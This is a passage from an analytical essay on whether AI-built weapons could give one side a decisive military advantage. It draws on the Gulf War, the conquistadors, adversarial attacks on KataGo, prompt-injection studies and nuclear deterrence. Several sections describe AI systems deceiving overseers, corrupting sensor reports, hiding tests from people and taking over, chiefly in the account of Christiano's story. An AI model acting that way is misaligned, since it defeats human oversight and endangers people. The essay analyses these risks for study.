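The casualty figures are better supported. About half of the 292 coalition deaths had non-hostile causes, such as accidents. Conetta (2003), in *The Wages of War*, estimates that 20,000 to 26,000 Iraqi soldiers died: about 9,000 field troops under air attack, 3,000 to 6,000 people at bases and other fixed targets (assuming 1.5 to 3 deaths per target), and 8,000 to 10,500 in ground operations. The US Air Force's survey of the war gives 10,000 to 12,000 deaths from the air and up to 10,000 casualties on the ground, according to Frontline's *iraqi death toll*. Mueller thinks the total was probably only a few thousand. Aschenbrenner's upper figure of 50,000 is therefore about twice what the better estimates support. His tank figure is close to US Central Command's March 1991 estimate of 3,700 out of 4,280, as reported by GulfLINK, but aircraft had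 destroyed a large share of those tanks before the ground war started.

Even with these corrections, the coalition lost very few soldiers. The defence analyst Stephen Biddle calculates in *Victory Misunderstood* (1996) that it lost fewer than one in 3,000, less than a tenth of Israel's loss rate in the Six-Day War of 1967. Most published forecasts had overestimated the losses more than tenfold.

### Why so few coalition soldiers died

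Biddle argues that neither superior technology nor Iraqi weakness can explain this result alone. The US Marines fought in tanks from the 1960s, without thermal sights (which detect heat and so work in darkness and dust), but lost fewer tanks than the army did with its newest model. If technology were enough, coalition units with older equipment should have suffered more. In mock battles at the army's training centre in the Mojave Desert, American units with the newest model almost always lost to a highly practised opponent using simulated T-72s, the Soviet-designed tanks of Iraq's Republican Guard.

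Mueller attributes the outcome mainly to Iraq's low morale and poor leadership. Biddle accepts that both were poor and that conscripts at the border surrendered in large numbers. But the Republican Guard and some regular armoured divisions fought. Biddle estimates that they had at least 600 tanks, more than the whole German army had in Normandy in July 1944. Other armies had faced badly outclassed opponents, as the British did against the Italians in North Africa in 1941, and still lost soldiers at ten or more times the coalition's rate.

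The best evidence comes from the Battle of 73 Easting. On 26 February 1991, in a sandstorm, three American cavalry troops ran into a Republican Guard brigade. One troop, with 9 tanks and 12 lighter armoured vehicles, destroyed 69 Iraqi armoured vehicles in about 40 minutes. By the end of the battle, the Iraqis had lost 113 armoured vehicles and destroyed one American vehicle.

The Iraqis made two mistakes that American equipment was especially well suited to exploit. First, they parked their vehicles on the surface behind heaps of loose sand, instead of digging them in below ground level as Western armies do. The heaps barely slowed a tank round and were the only landmarks on a flat plain. Second, Iraqi lookouts failed to warn the main force that the Americans were coming. After weeks of bombing, many Iraqi crews mistook the first explosions for an air raid and ran to their shelters, leaving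 their tanks empty.

The US Army and the Institute for Defense Analyses later refought the battle in a computer simulation, changing the equipment and correcting the mistakes. In the results below, "control of the air" refers to its indirect effect of leaving fewer Iraqi crews in their vehicles.

| American advantages | Iraqi mistakes | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|
| Thermal sights and control of the air | Poor positions and no warning | 2 |
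| Thermal sights and control of the air | No warning | 5 |
| Thermal sights and control of the air | Poor positions | About 2 |
| Thermal sights and control of the air | Neither | Almost 50 |
| Control of the air | Poor positions and no warning | 16 |
| Control of the air | Poor positions | 39 |
| Neither | Poor positions and no warning | 40 |

Almost 50 vehicles was more than 70% of the American force. Properly dug-in Iraqi vehicles stayed hidden until their crews could see a target, so the Americans couldn't shoot at them from long range and had to fight at close quarters. American skill mattered too. When the simulated Americans kept all their advantages but arrived in a straggling column, their losses rose from 2 to more than 25.

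Biddle concludes that new technology increases the advantage of skilled armies over unskilled ones but matters much less between equally skilled armies. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, the political scientist Alex Weisiger (2025) similarly expects advanced AI to bring large gains against unprepared militaries and smaller gains against capable militaries that lack it.

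The table is also less encouraging for a weaker side than this conclusion suggests. Against the full American equipment, correcting one mistake made almost no difference, and the Iraqis had to correct both. Biddle notes that the more advanced the attacker's technology, the closer to perfect the defence must be. Real armies always make some mistakes, so an attacker with a large enough technological lead might beat any of them.

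The simulation covers one battle on flat desert in unusual weather. It also keeps the American plan fixed, but a real commander losing most of his vehicles would probably have stopped and called for artillery or aircraft. The figure of 50 may therefore be too high. The finding that skill and technology multiply each other's effects is better supported, because it also fits the Marines' experience and the mock battles in the Mojave.

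### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

The Spanish and Portuguese conquests of the early sixteenth century seem to show that a few hundred men could conquer with a much smaller technological lead than the wealthy coalition had in the Gulf War. Kokotajlo uses three of these conquests to argue that an AI system could take over much of the world without overwhelming technology.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. Within about two and a half years he conquered the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlán. Francisco Pizarro reached the even larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, invited the emperor to a meeting and took him hostage. Between 1506 and 1513 Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, captured ports around the Indian Ocean from states that sometimes had more cannons than he did.

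Kokotajlo argues that the Spanish conquistadors' weapons were better than their opponents', but not much better. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he points out that Spanish guns took about two minutes to reload, that the conquistadors fought mostly with swords, and that many Spaniards in Mexico exchanged their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour. He doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and training could have conquered Mexico. He thinks the conquistadors also had more strategic and diplomatic skill, which came from experience. The Spanish had already conquered the Canary Islands, and Pizarro could copy Cortés, whereas the Aztecs and Incas had never met Europeans.

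In his model, conquerors succeed by winning allies. A small force beats one rival, recruits from the losers and from that rival's enemies, and fights the next battle with a larger army. A modest initial advantage can grow this way until it is enough to conquer an empire.

But the same model makes the victories weaker examples of a technological lead. At the final assault on Tenochtitlán in 1521, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, so his army was about 99% indigenous. It was also comparable in size to the Aztec force. Many of the allies had their own quarrel with the Aztecs. In Peru, Pizarro arrived at the end of a civil war between two brothers, and some Inca generals later joined him. Even so, the Spanish took about four decades to gain full control.

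Disease also contributed heavily to the Spanish conquests. Smallpox reached the Incas before Pizarro did, killing the emperor Huayna Capac and his heir, which led to the civil war. Kokotajlo replies that even an empire that had lost 90% of its strength would still have been vastly stronger than Pizarro on paper. Critics answer that a society that has lost most of its people and leaders has far less than a tenth of its former strength, because too few people are left to give orders or bring in the harvest. This objection is good for Peru but weaker for Mexico, where Cortés took the Aztec emperor hostage before smallpox arrived, and the disease then struck his allies as well as his enemies. Disease nonetheless helped the Spanish stay in power after their victory.

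Europeans had gunpowder and steel in Africa for centuries, but they could not conquer most of the interior with these alone. They did so only in the late nineteenth century, when quinine protected them from malaria.

Afonso is Kokotajlo's strongest example, because neither plague nor civil war explains his success. However, he wanted ports, not whole empires. He had better ships and local allies, and could choose which port to attack and when. Even so, he failed to take Aden, near the entrance to the Red Sea, in 1513. His campaign shows that a small force with a modest lead can seize important positions, but not that it can rule the states behind them.

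### Leads that did not bring control

The American atomic monopoly is the closest thing in modern history to sole possession of a decisive weapon. It lasted four years, from 1945 to the first Soviet test in August 1949. In calendar time, that was longer than the one-to-three-year lead that Aschenbrenner thinks could be decisive with superintelligence. Yet in those four years communists took power in Czechoslovakia with Soviet backing, and the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin for almost a year. The United States responded to the blockade by flying in food and coal.

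This restraint had practical as well as political reasons. The United States had only about 50 bombs in mid-1948, and its bombers would have had to fly through Soviet defences to drop them. Commenters on Katja Grace's summary of Bostrom disagreed about whether an early attack could have worked. One suggested that the United States could have bombed Soviet cities and then built more bombs before the Soviet Union recovered. Another replied that the Soviet Union had survived losing a large part of its territory and most of its manufacturing in 1941 and 1942, and would probably have overrun the rest of Europe. Nobody can test either scenario, but the second commenter was right that a few dozen bombs alone would not have been enough for world domination.

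This case counts against the idea that the sole owner of a terrible weapon automatically gets its way. It is weaker evidence against Aschenbrenner's argument, because he expects AI to turn a lead of a few years into a technology gap of decades. Military technology advanced at an ordinary pace in the late 1940s, so a four-year lead meant a technology gap of about four years.

In Afghanistan the gap was much wider. American forces and their Afghan allies drove the Taliban from power within about two months in late 2001. The United States then spent about $2.3 trillion on the war, fighting in a country whose economy was less than a thousandth the size of the American one. It withdrew in 2021, and the Taliban returned to power. Weisiger points out that a lack of military capacity was not why the United States failed to impose its preferred form of government.

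The United States may have lost in Afghanistan because it was fighting a limited war. It valued the outcome less than the Taliban did, and refused to accept the losses or commit the atrocities that total victory might have required. A country fighting for its survival would accept far more. Afghanistan is therefore good evidence about what a technological lead achieves in a limited war, which is the most common kind, but weaker evidence about what it would achieve in a struggle for world domination.

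Advanced AI could also change the task of occupation. Aschenbrenner imagines millions of robotic police and AI systems that assess every citizen for signs of dissent. Such surveillance would make it much harder for insurgents to survive by hiding among civilians. Weisiger expects people to distrust messages they suspect of being AI propaganda, which could strengthen nationalist resistance. This is plausible, but distrust alone would not keep resistance fighters from being found. If AI systems were acting against people for goals of their own, they might have no reason to govern anyone, and the difficulties of occupation would then give people little protection.

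### How an army catches up with a weapon

When a new weapon does not win the war at once, the other side usually finds a countermeasure. The process has five steps, and the German magnetic mine of 1939 illustrates each of them:

1. Notice that something new is happening. In the autumn of 1939, ships began to sink in British waters that minesweepers had already cleared.
2. Identify the weapon. Ordinary sweepers cut the cables of floating mines, so they could not remove mines that lay on the seabed. The navy suspected magnetic mines, which Britain itself had used in 1918, but needed one to examine.
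3. Explain how it works. On the night of 22 November a German aircraft dropped a mine on the mudflats at Shoeburyness, in the Thames estuary. A naval team under John Ouvry took it apart at low tide the next day, and specialists soon established how the magnetism of a passing steel ship set it off.
4. Counter it. Engineers cancelled most of a ship's magnetism by running an electric current through cables around the hull. They also built sweepers that towed electrified cables to explode the mines at a safe distance.
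5. Distribute the countermeasure. Shipyards then had to treat thousands of ships, and the navy had to equip and train crews for the new sweepers.

About six months passed between the first mines and widespread protection against them. It took more than two months to get hold of a mine, but only a few days to explain how it worked, because the physics was familiar. Treating the ships then took a long time.

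If the British had known nothing about magnetism, they would have had to rely on trial and error, like the besiegers facing an air conditioner. They could have observed that wooden boats passed safely over places where steel ships sank, but they might have lost a steel ship each time they tried a protection that failed.

A military that understands a weapon may still be unable to counter it. Germany later developed a mine that reacted to the drop in water pressure beneath a moving ship. British engineers understood the principle and had worked on similar mines, but when the Germans used theirs off Normandy in 1944, the Allies still had no good way to sweep them. Ships had to move slowly to reduce the danger.

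In Ukraine the cycle runs much faster, with changes often taking weeks or a few months, compared with the six months the British needed for the mine. Small drones are cheap, and their makers can change a radio frequency or software without building a new factory. When jammers broke the radio link between drones and their pilots, engineers switched frequencies, and from 2024 both sides increasingly used drones controlled through a thin trailing optical fibre, which jammers cannot affect.

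Weisiger uses the war to argue that every innovation produces countermeasures, including simple ones. Besides jamming systems, both armies use netting, which can stop a drone even if the soldiers behind it don't know how the drone's guidance works. He adds that a weapon that gives one side a large advantage becomes the other side's main target. An army with superior AI would therefore keep losing equipment and would depend on how quickly its factories could replace it.

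### When failing to understand a weapon is decisive

In the Gulf War, the Iraqis' lack of understanding mattered in one way, when crews mistook tank fire for an air raid and hid in the wrong place. But even without knowing about thermal sights, they could have avoided this mistake by posting lookouts, as Western armies have done since at least the First World War, and protected their vehicles by digging them in deeper.

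The Incas also faced an unfamiliar enemy. One commenter on Kokotajlo's talk cites Jared Diamond's argument that the Spanish did things outside the Incas' frame of reference, such as inviting an emperor to talk and then kidnapping him. The commenter calls this a weak kind of cognitive uncontainability. Another replies that the Incas understood deception but lacked experience of first contact with strangers. Later events fit the second explanation. By 1536 Manco Inca, whom the Spanish had installed as a puppet ruler, was leading a rebellion that wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements. His followers had learned to fight the Spanish within a few years, though too late to win.

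French and British generals understood German tanks and aircraft in 1940, but France fell because they misjudged where the main attack would come. Weisiger argues that if they had recognised the German plan sooner, they might have cut off and encircled the attacking army. A superintelligent adviser could perhaps find better plans of this sort without inventing new weapons, but Weisiger thinks they would still be gambles.

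The atomic bombing of Japan shows that understanding a weapon is little help without a countermeasure. Two days after the attack on Hiroshima, the physicist Yoshio Nishina inspected the ruins and confirmed that the bomb was atomic, but knowing the physics gave Japan no means of stopping another one. Japan announced its surrender a week later. It was already close to defeat, and historians disagree about how much the bombs and the Soviet Union's entry into the war each contributed to the surrender.

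The harm from being slow to understand a weapon depends on how often new versions arrive. Suppose an attacker introduces a new version every L months, and the defender needs C months to counter each one. The weapon works without effective opposition for C/L of the time, or all of the time if C is larger than L. To use invented figures, if a new version arrives every twelve months and the defender needs four months to counter it, the defender is exposed a third of the time. If failing to understand the weapon adds four months, this rises to two thirds. If new versions arrive every three months, the defender is always exposed, even without that delay.

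A defender's failure to understand a weapon therefore helps the attacker most when the weapon's first use ends the war, or when the weapon changes faster than the defender can respond. A technology explosion could produce the second situation by shortening L. The defender's own AI systems could also shorten C, especially the steps of identifying and explaining the weapon, but they would have more trouble speeding up the refitting of thousands of ships. If that physical work takes longer than the weapon lasts, even a complete explanation on the first day would not save the defender.

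### Why the record is weak evidence about larger gaps

People remember the Gulf War and Cortés because the results were lopsided. A fair test would start with every war in which one side had a clear technological lead, then count how often that side won and what it gained. Kokotajlo partly tried to avoid cherry-picking. After considering Cortés and Pizarro, he predicted that he would find a third conqueror of the same kind, and then found Afonso. But a search for successful conquerors misses those who failed.

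The Spanish failed, for example, to conquer most of the Mapuche territory in southern Chile, which remained independent until the nineteenth century. Lautaro, a young Mapuche who had served the Spanish governor Pedro de Valdivia as a groom, escaped and taught his people to fight cavalry. In 1553 they defeated and killed Valdivia. The Mapuche also learned to ride captured horses. The Spanish used much the same technology against them as against the Incas, but the Mapuche were harder to conquer, partly because they had no emperor to kidnap and no capital to seize.

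Technology is also hard to separate from everything else that differed between the two sides. Countries with better weapons often have more money, better training and more experience of distant wars, and in the Americas the invaders brought diseases to which they were largely immune. Biddle could vary one factor at a time because he had an unusually detailed simulation of one battle, but nobody can do that for the fall of the Inca empire.

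The larger problem is that the effects of a technological gap may change abruptly once it is wide enough. At Kokotajlo's talk, Daniel Filan suggested that armour that enemy weapons could not penetrate would be a godlike power in a sense, because its owner could keep attacking without being hurt. Kokotajlo answered that the Spanish never had this protection. Many died in battle, and they were nearly wiped out several times. The Iraqis in Biddle's simulation could also destroy American tanks at short enough range, which is why better tactics helped them so much. But an infantry division from 1914 would have no way to hit a modern bomber at high altitude, even with excellent trenches and lookouts.

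Aschenbrenner imagines a century of military progress in less than a decade. With a gap that wide, skill, allies and simple countermeasures might no longer make up for the weaker side's inferior weapons. The Gulf War cannot show how wide a gap that would take, because the two sides' weapons were 20 to 30 years apart and they could still destroy each other's tanks.

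## Can a side rely on weapons its own people do not understand?

An attacker gains surprise from a weapon its enemy can't understand. But if nobody on the attacker's side understands the weapon either, commanders have to decide whether to trust it with the outcome of a war. They need to know when it will fail, what it will do besides harm the enemy, and whether they can control it.

An explanation of how a weapon works helps with all of this. Engineers who know which radio frequencies a jammer blocks can tell their own pilots to avoid them. But if they don't know how an AI-designed germ spreads, they can't promise that it will spare their own population. Whether a weapon will obey orders is the hardest thing to test, because a drone could return to base every time its crew recalled it in peacetime and still contain software that ignores the order after a certain date.

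A military that doesn't understand how a weapon works has to rely on tests, and it can learn from them only how the weapon performs in similar conditions. The Mark 14 torpedo, which American submarines used in the Second World War, ran about three metres too deep, partly because engineers had tested it with practice warheads that were lighter than real ones. Its magnetic trigger, which they had tested off New England, often failed in the Pacific, where the Earth's magnetic field is different. Its contact trigger tended to jam when the torpedo hit a ship squarely. The navy took nearly two years to correct these faults, although its engineers knew how every part of the torpedo worked.

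An enemy makes the problem worse by looking for conditions that the tests left out. Suppose, with invented figures, that a guidance system always fails in one combination of conditions out of 10,000 and works in the rest. Random trials would put its reliability at about 99.99%, and a run of 3,000 trials would have about a three-in-four chance of missing the fault. An enemy who discovered that combination could try to create it in every battle, and the system would fail whenever the enemy succeeded.

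### The attacks on KataGo

The best evidence that this can happen to a superhuman system comes from the board game Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The attacking program could run KataGo's neural network on any position to see how it would respond, but couldn't see the numbers inside the network.

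The first attack exploited the rule that a game of Go ends when both players pass. The attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules in use. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without look-ahead, and its training took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

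The researchers repeated the training against the repaired version of KataGo and got a completely different attack. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The new attacker placed a small group of stones, let KataGo surround it with a ring, and then surrounded the ring. KataGo had many opportunities to save its stones, but it typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring.

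This attack won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 steps of look-ahead per move, enough to play much better than any person. KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games when it used ten million steps, which take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer. The attacker is generally a poor Go player, and human amateurs can beat it.

People can also use the trick. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the research team, learned it from records of the attacker's games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine free stones, a head start with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other players have since used the ring trick against several of the top Go programs. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, describes it as simple enough for an amateur to repeat.

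### Repairs that did not last

From December 2022, KataGo's team started 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which the trick was already under way. By May 2023, the original attacker could win none of 50 games against the new version. But after further training, the attacker won 47% of 400 games with a slight variation of the trick.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences and trained new attackers against each.

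| Defence | Look-ahead steps per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Practice from hand-picked ring positions (December 2023 version) | 512 | 91% |
| The same, with more positions (May 2024 version) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | 65,536 | 42% |
| A new network design, the vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The 91% came from a new attack in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason. All the other attacks in the table used a ring. To a person, the variations are barely different and no harder to defend against, but the defended programs responded to each as if it were new. Some of the attackers also took little computing power, including one that won 81% of its games with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the program it beat.

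The defences did help. That same attacker won only 4% of games when the program looked ahead 4,096 steps instead of 512. Over the nine rounds, finding attacks also took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist each one once it was known.

David Wu, who created KataGo, says in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* that the program now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, but he considers the underlying problem unsolved. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a KataGo developer explains that rings come in an enormous number of variations, depending on their size, the stones inside them and the groups around them. Rings are rare in the games KataGo plays against itself, so it sees too few to learn the general idea, which people usually grasp after a few examples. KataGo has since adopted a transformer design that makes it stronger,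 according to AI Sensei's *Transformers are here*. But the ring trick also beat the transformer that Tseng and colleagues built, so KataGo's greater strength is not a good reason to think the weakness has gone.

### What carries over to war

Several of these findings probably apply to weapons. Excellent average performance doesn't rule out a fault that a much weaker opponent can exploit, and a system's estimate of its chance of winning can stay high until just before it loses. A fix can also fail against a variation that people would regard as the same trick. Secrecy may be only a partial defence, since an enemy could practise on a public system and then attack a secret one trained in a similar way. The original ring attacker won 6.1% and 3.5% of its games against two other superhuman programs it had never trained on, and people who understood the trick did much better.

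In other ways, the attacker's task would be harder in war than in Go. The researchers could play as many games as they liked against a copy of KataGo that never changed. An army usually has no copy of its enemy's system, gets only a few attempts, and loses lives when they fail. The system's owner can also change the software between battles, or stop using it after several similar defeats. On the other hand, war allows many more kinds of move than Go, so the owner is more likely to miss a weakness.

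KataGo is also a narrow system that can't read a warning about rings and act on it. A general AI might understand such a warning as quickly as a person, so the Go results are better evidence about weapons trained in a similar way than about superintelligence.

The attacks on KataGo also give little reason to think that a side without AI could find such weaknesses. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many players had studied its games, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness until they trained an AI system to look for one. The ring attack took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. A state somewhat behind in AI could run that kind of search, but a state far behind might not be able to.

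In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo by more ordinary means. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that he won two games out of three with a two-stone head start. Some analysts had thought he might need as many as six. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*, the two stones were worth about 18 points. In his first win, Shin followed a known sequence of more than 50 moves without a mistake, which settled a quarter of the board and left less room for complications. Similarly, a defender with more troops and well-prepared positions might be able to limit the ways a more intelligent opponent could outplay it. Shin warned that he couldn't be confident of winning consistently with the same head start.

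### Can AI find its own weaknesses first?

Weisiger expects military AI to have blind spots that motivated enemies could find, especially when a state first deploys it. He bases this on present AI systems, which can solve difficult problems but also make unexpected, basic mistakes. He concludes that a military AI that outperformed people on average would bring fewer dramatic gains and more surprising failures than many people assume.

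One reply is that the owner can use AI to look for the blind spots first. The owner has the complete system, can run simulated battles before any real one, and may have more computing power than its enemy. *GPT-Red* (2026) gives some support for this. The researchers trained attacking and defending language models against each other, using prompt injections, planted instructions meant to make an AI system disobey its user. As training went on, the defenders got steadily better at resisting attacks in tests outside their training. Attackers trained against a single defender tended to learn tricks that worked less well on others, which suggests that training both sides together helps.

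This is a better result than Tseng and colleagues got from nine rounds of attack and repair in Go. But *GPT-Red* reports average resistance, which can rise while some attacks still work. An attacker needs only one success and can adapt to each new defence. *AutoDojo* (2026), for example, is a system that rewrites prompt injections until they get past a given defence. If the defender trains a detector on AutoDojo's attacks, it searches again for wording that the new detector misses.

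The defences that held up best against *AutoDojo* restricted where an AI system could get the details of an action, rather than trying to recognise malicious text. For example, an assistant might be able to send money only to an account number its user had typed, whatever it read in an email. A military could similarly build a drone that accepts target coordinates only over an encrypted link, or that carries too little fuel to reach its own side's cities. Engineers can check limits like these without understanding the rest of the weapon. But the limits can't prevent failures within them, such as a drone attacking the wrong vehicle at the right coordinates.

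Self-testing would therefore probably remove the faults that a poor or hurried enemy could find, but it would protect less well against an enemy with comparable AI and plenty of time.

### Speed or trust

A state could refuse to use any weapon its own people don't understand, but this would slow it down. If weapons technology were progressing at ten times the ordinary pace, a six-month review of each design would leave its forces five years of ordinary progress behind what its AI systems could already supply.

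Human approval would also take time in battle. Suppose an officer needs 30 seconds to judge whether to shoot at an incoming drone, and 600 drones arrive within five minutes. The defender would need 60 officers making decisions without a break. Fewer officers would be enough if they approved whatever the AI system recommended, but their approval would then add little except delay.

A rival that dropped these requirements would be faster, but it would have to trust AI systems whose loyalty nobody could confirm. Paul Christiano explored where this could lead in a 2021 short story. AI systems first help design drones and advise the US military on what to buy. Officials know they are losing track of what a war would look like, but they fear that falling even a few years behind China would make the US irrelevant. Before long, people can judge the systems only by results, such as whether American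 cities stay safe in war games.

In one war game, the drones let the enemy take a city because they can corrupt its outgoing communications to make everything there seem fine. People respond by adding satellites and other sensors, and by penalising systems for deception discovered later. This works for years. But AI systems also design, build and maintain the new sensors, and eventually nobody can tell whether a factory is making household goods or weapons without asking another AI system. Alarms still go off, but people can't tell which are real. Finally, the machines take control of the sensors and data centres, and people are dead or powerless while every report still looks good.

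A reader asked why an AI inspector wouldn't earn a reward by exposing the plot. Christiano replied that it would, if it could show people evidence they understood. The story assumes that the dangerous plans don't look clearly bad to people even after someone has pointed out every possible catch. He doesn't think this is the most likely future, partly because he expects people to have more time to solve such problems with AI's help. People lose control in the story because they can't check what their own defences are doing, so it depends on the premise that people can't understand the technology. Aschenbrenner's argument doesn't need that premise.

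Christiano (2023), in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, argues that AI systems can be expected to do the fighting in a future war because decisions have to be fast and one side often makes a conflict complicated on purpose. He also explains why punishing a system's mistakes may not make it loyal. The system could learn to behave well or to keep anyone from discovering its bad behaviour, and Christiano thinks it is unclear which training would produce. Even in his optimistic scenarios, AI systems could take over if they all wanted to, and people are safe because they have good reason to be confident that the systems won't.

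Both the United States and China have said that people should keep control of at least some military decisions. China's 2021 position paper on military AI called for human control of weapon systems. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

These statements show that both governments recognise the danger, but they don't resolve the dilemma. The 2024 agreement doesn't cover conventional weapons, and an officer who approves a plan without understanding it controls the decision only in name. Each side would also have trouble confirming that the other was keeping its word, since a drone that waits for human approval can look identical to one that doesn't. *The Singleton Paradox* also questions how people could take part in the decisions at all if AI systems developed ideas about war that human minds couldn't grasp.

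A state could choose a different balance for different decisions. It could let AI systems shoot down incoming missiles within seconds but require people to approve any attack on a rival's territory, where a delay often does less harm and a mistake could do far more. This would limit the damage from a disloyal system, provided that the people approving the attack had some source of information the system didn't control.

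### When AI systems are the enemy

If AI systems fought people for goals of their own, they wouldn't have to explain their weapons to a human owner or wait for a general to review and approve the designs. People's inability to understand the weapons would then help the AI systems, without creating the risk it creates for a state.

Hostile AI systems would still need to know whether their weapons worked. KataGo's mistaken confidence shows that a superhuman system can fail to detect its own weaknesses. The hostile systems might also have to hide their tests from people, and a simulation is easier to hide than a missile launch. If they built more advanced AI systems to help, they couldn't be sure that the new systems shared their goals.

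The AI systems would also need electricity, chips, factories and raw materials, which people could cut off as long as they controlled the supply. Christiano thought in February 2023 that people would probably be fine even if every system trained with deep learning, the method behind today's AI, turned on them at once. In his talk, he placed the danger later, when AI systems already run the factories, data centres and much of the military. How much control people have handed over by then could matter more than whether they understand the weapons used against them.

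If the hostile systems were copies of a company's model, people might have an advantage that armies rarely have, because the company could practise against its own copy, much as Wang and colleagues practised against KataGo. This would help less if the hostile systems had changed themselves since they were copied. It would also require other AI systems that were reliably on the human side.

Opacity could also make such a war more likely to start. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies a standard theory in which war is a failure of bargaining. Fighting destroys resources, so both sides would do better to divide them in a way that reflects their chances of winning. They may fail to reach a bargain if they disagree about those chances. In an invented example, each side expects its own losses from a war to equal 10% of everything at stake. If both think the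 AI systems have a 50% chance of winning, the AI systems will accept any share above 40%, and people will concede up to 60%. But if the AI systems put their chance at 70% and people put it at 30%, the AI systems will demand at least 60% and people will offer at most 40%. No bargain is possible when the two estimates differ by more than the combined losses from fighting.

Goldstein expects large disagreements because AI capabilities are hard to measure, people can't see how the systems reason, and a war between humans and AI systems would have no precedent. A bargain might not last, since the AI systems could keep growing stronger and demand better terms. The two sides might also struggle to agree on limits to the fighting. Human enemies can agree to spare each other's cities or prisoners, but AI systems may have neither.

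His analysis covers AI systems with roughly human-level power. A much stronger system might expect to win while losing almost nothing, and would then have little reason to bargain.

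## Could AI-developed weapons defeat a nuclear-armed power?

A nuclear-armed state can destroy an attacker's cities without first defeating its army, which makes it the hardest opponent for a side that relies on better technology. Its protection is a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first attack. A side with a lead in AI would have to remove or get around that ability to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

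Even a small nuclear arsenal gives a state a lot of protection. The political scientist James Fearon, writing in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), points out that North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet is fairly safe from invasion. Fearon compares war between states without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the bigger, stronger or more skilful side wins. A confrontation between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about what is at stake. An economic boom driven by AI would help a state much less in this kind of confrontation than in a war without nuclear weapons.

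Nuclear weapons do not protect everything a state cares about. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) note that the American arsenal did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the invasion did not threaten the survival of the United States. They expect a state with far better AI to win many wars of this kind. If the United States lost the AI race, it could still defend its own territory but probably couldn't use nuclear threats to stop Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call this supremacy "subnuclear dominance". They distinguish it from a "strategic monopoly", in which one state overturns the nuclear balance and can do as it likes with its rivals.

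Winning a battle, disarming a nuclear rival and governing that rival afterwards are separate achievements. A large lead in AI would probably make battles much easier to win, although Fearon guesses that once both sides have advanced AI, it will favour defenders, since attackers have to cross open ground under better surveillance and heavier fire. The main dispute is about disarming a rival. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) lists what an attacker would have to do almost simultaneously: keep the rival from launching as soon as it detects the attack, destroy its submarines, mobile launchers and silos, and intercept any missiles that survive. The attacker's leaders would also have to overcome their own reluctance to use nuclear weapons.

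### Cyberattack on military systems

AI systems can find flaws in software and write programs that exploit them. An attacker could use such programs to blind a rival's early-warning systems, block its orders or disable its equipment. Cyberattacks need few factories, so they could be available early in an intelligence explosion. Aschenbrenner suggests that the first superintelligences might shut down older militaries by hacking alone, before anyone had put them to wider use. But the attacker needs a way into the target's networks and usually has to stay there undetected until the attack begins.

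AI hacking improved quickly in 2026. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, tests models on "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model tries to break into. In spring 2026, a version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. The Mythos version also completed a second range, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that AI cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. The change raised the implied growth from nearly threefold to nearly sixfold a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded the faster trend.

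These ranges were easier than a military target because they had no active defenders and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. In an attack on a nuclear command network, a single alarm could reveal the attack or even start the war.

Defenders can use the same models to find and repair their own flaws. Anthropic gave them a head start by initially restricting Mythos Preview to a group of defensive partners (Airbus Protect, 2026). In ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, says that AI automates both attack and defence, and that whoever moves first gains a "significant but perishable" advantage. The first state to get a much better model can repair its own systems before anyone attacks them, and plant hidden access in its rivals' systems before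 the rivals repair them. The advantage shrinks if the rivals get similar models, but a state without access to such models could remain exposed for much longer.

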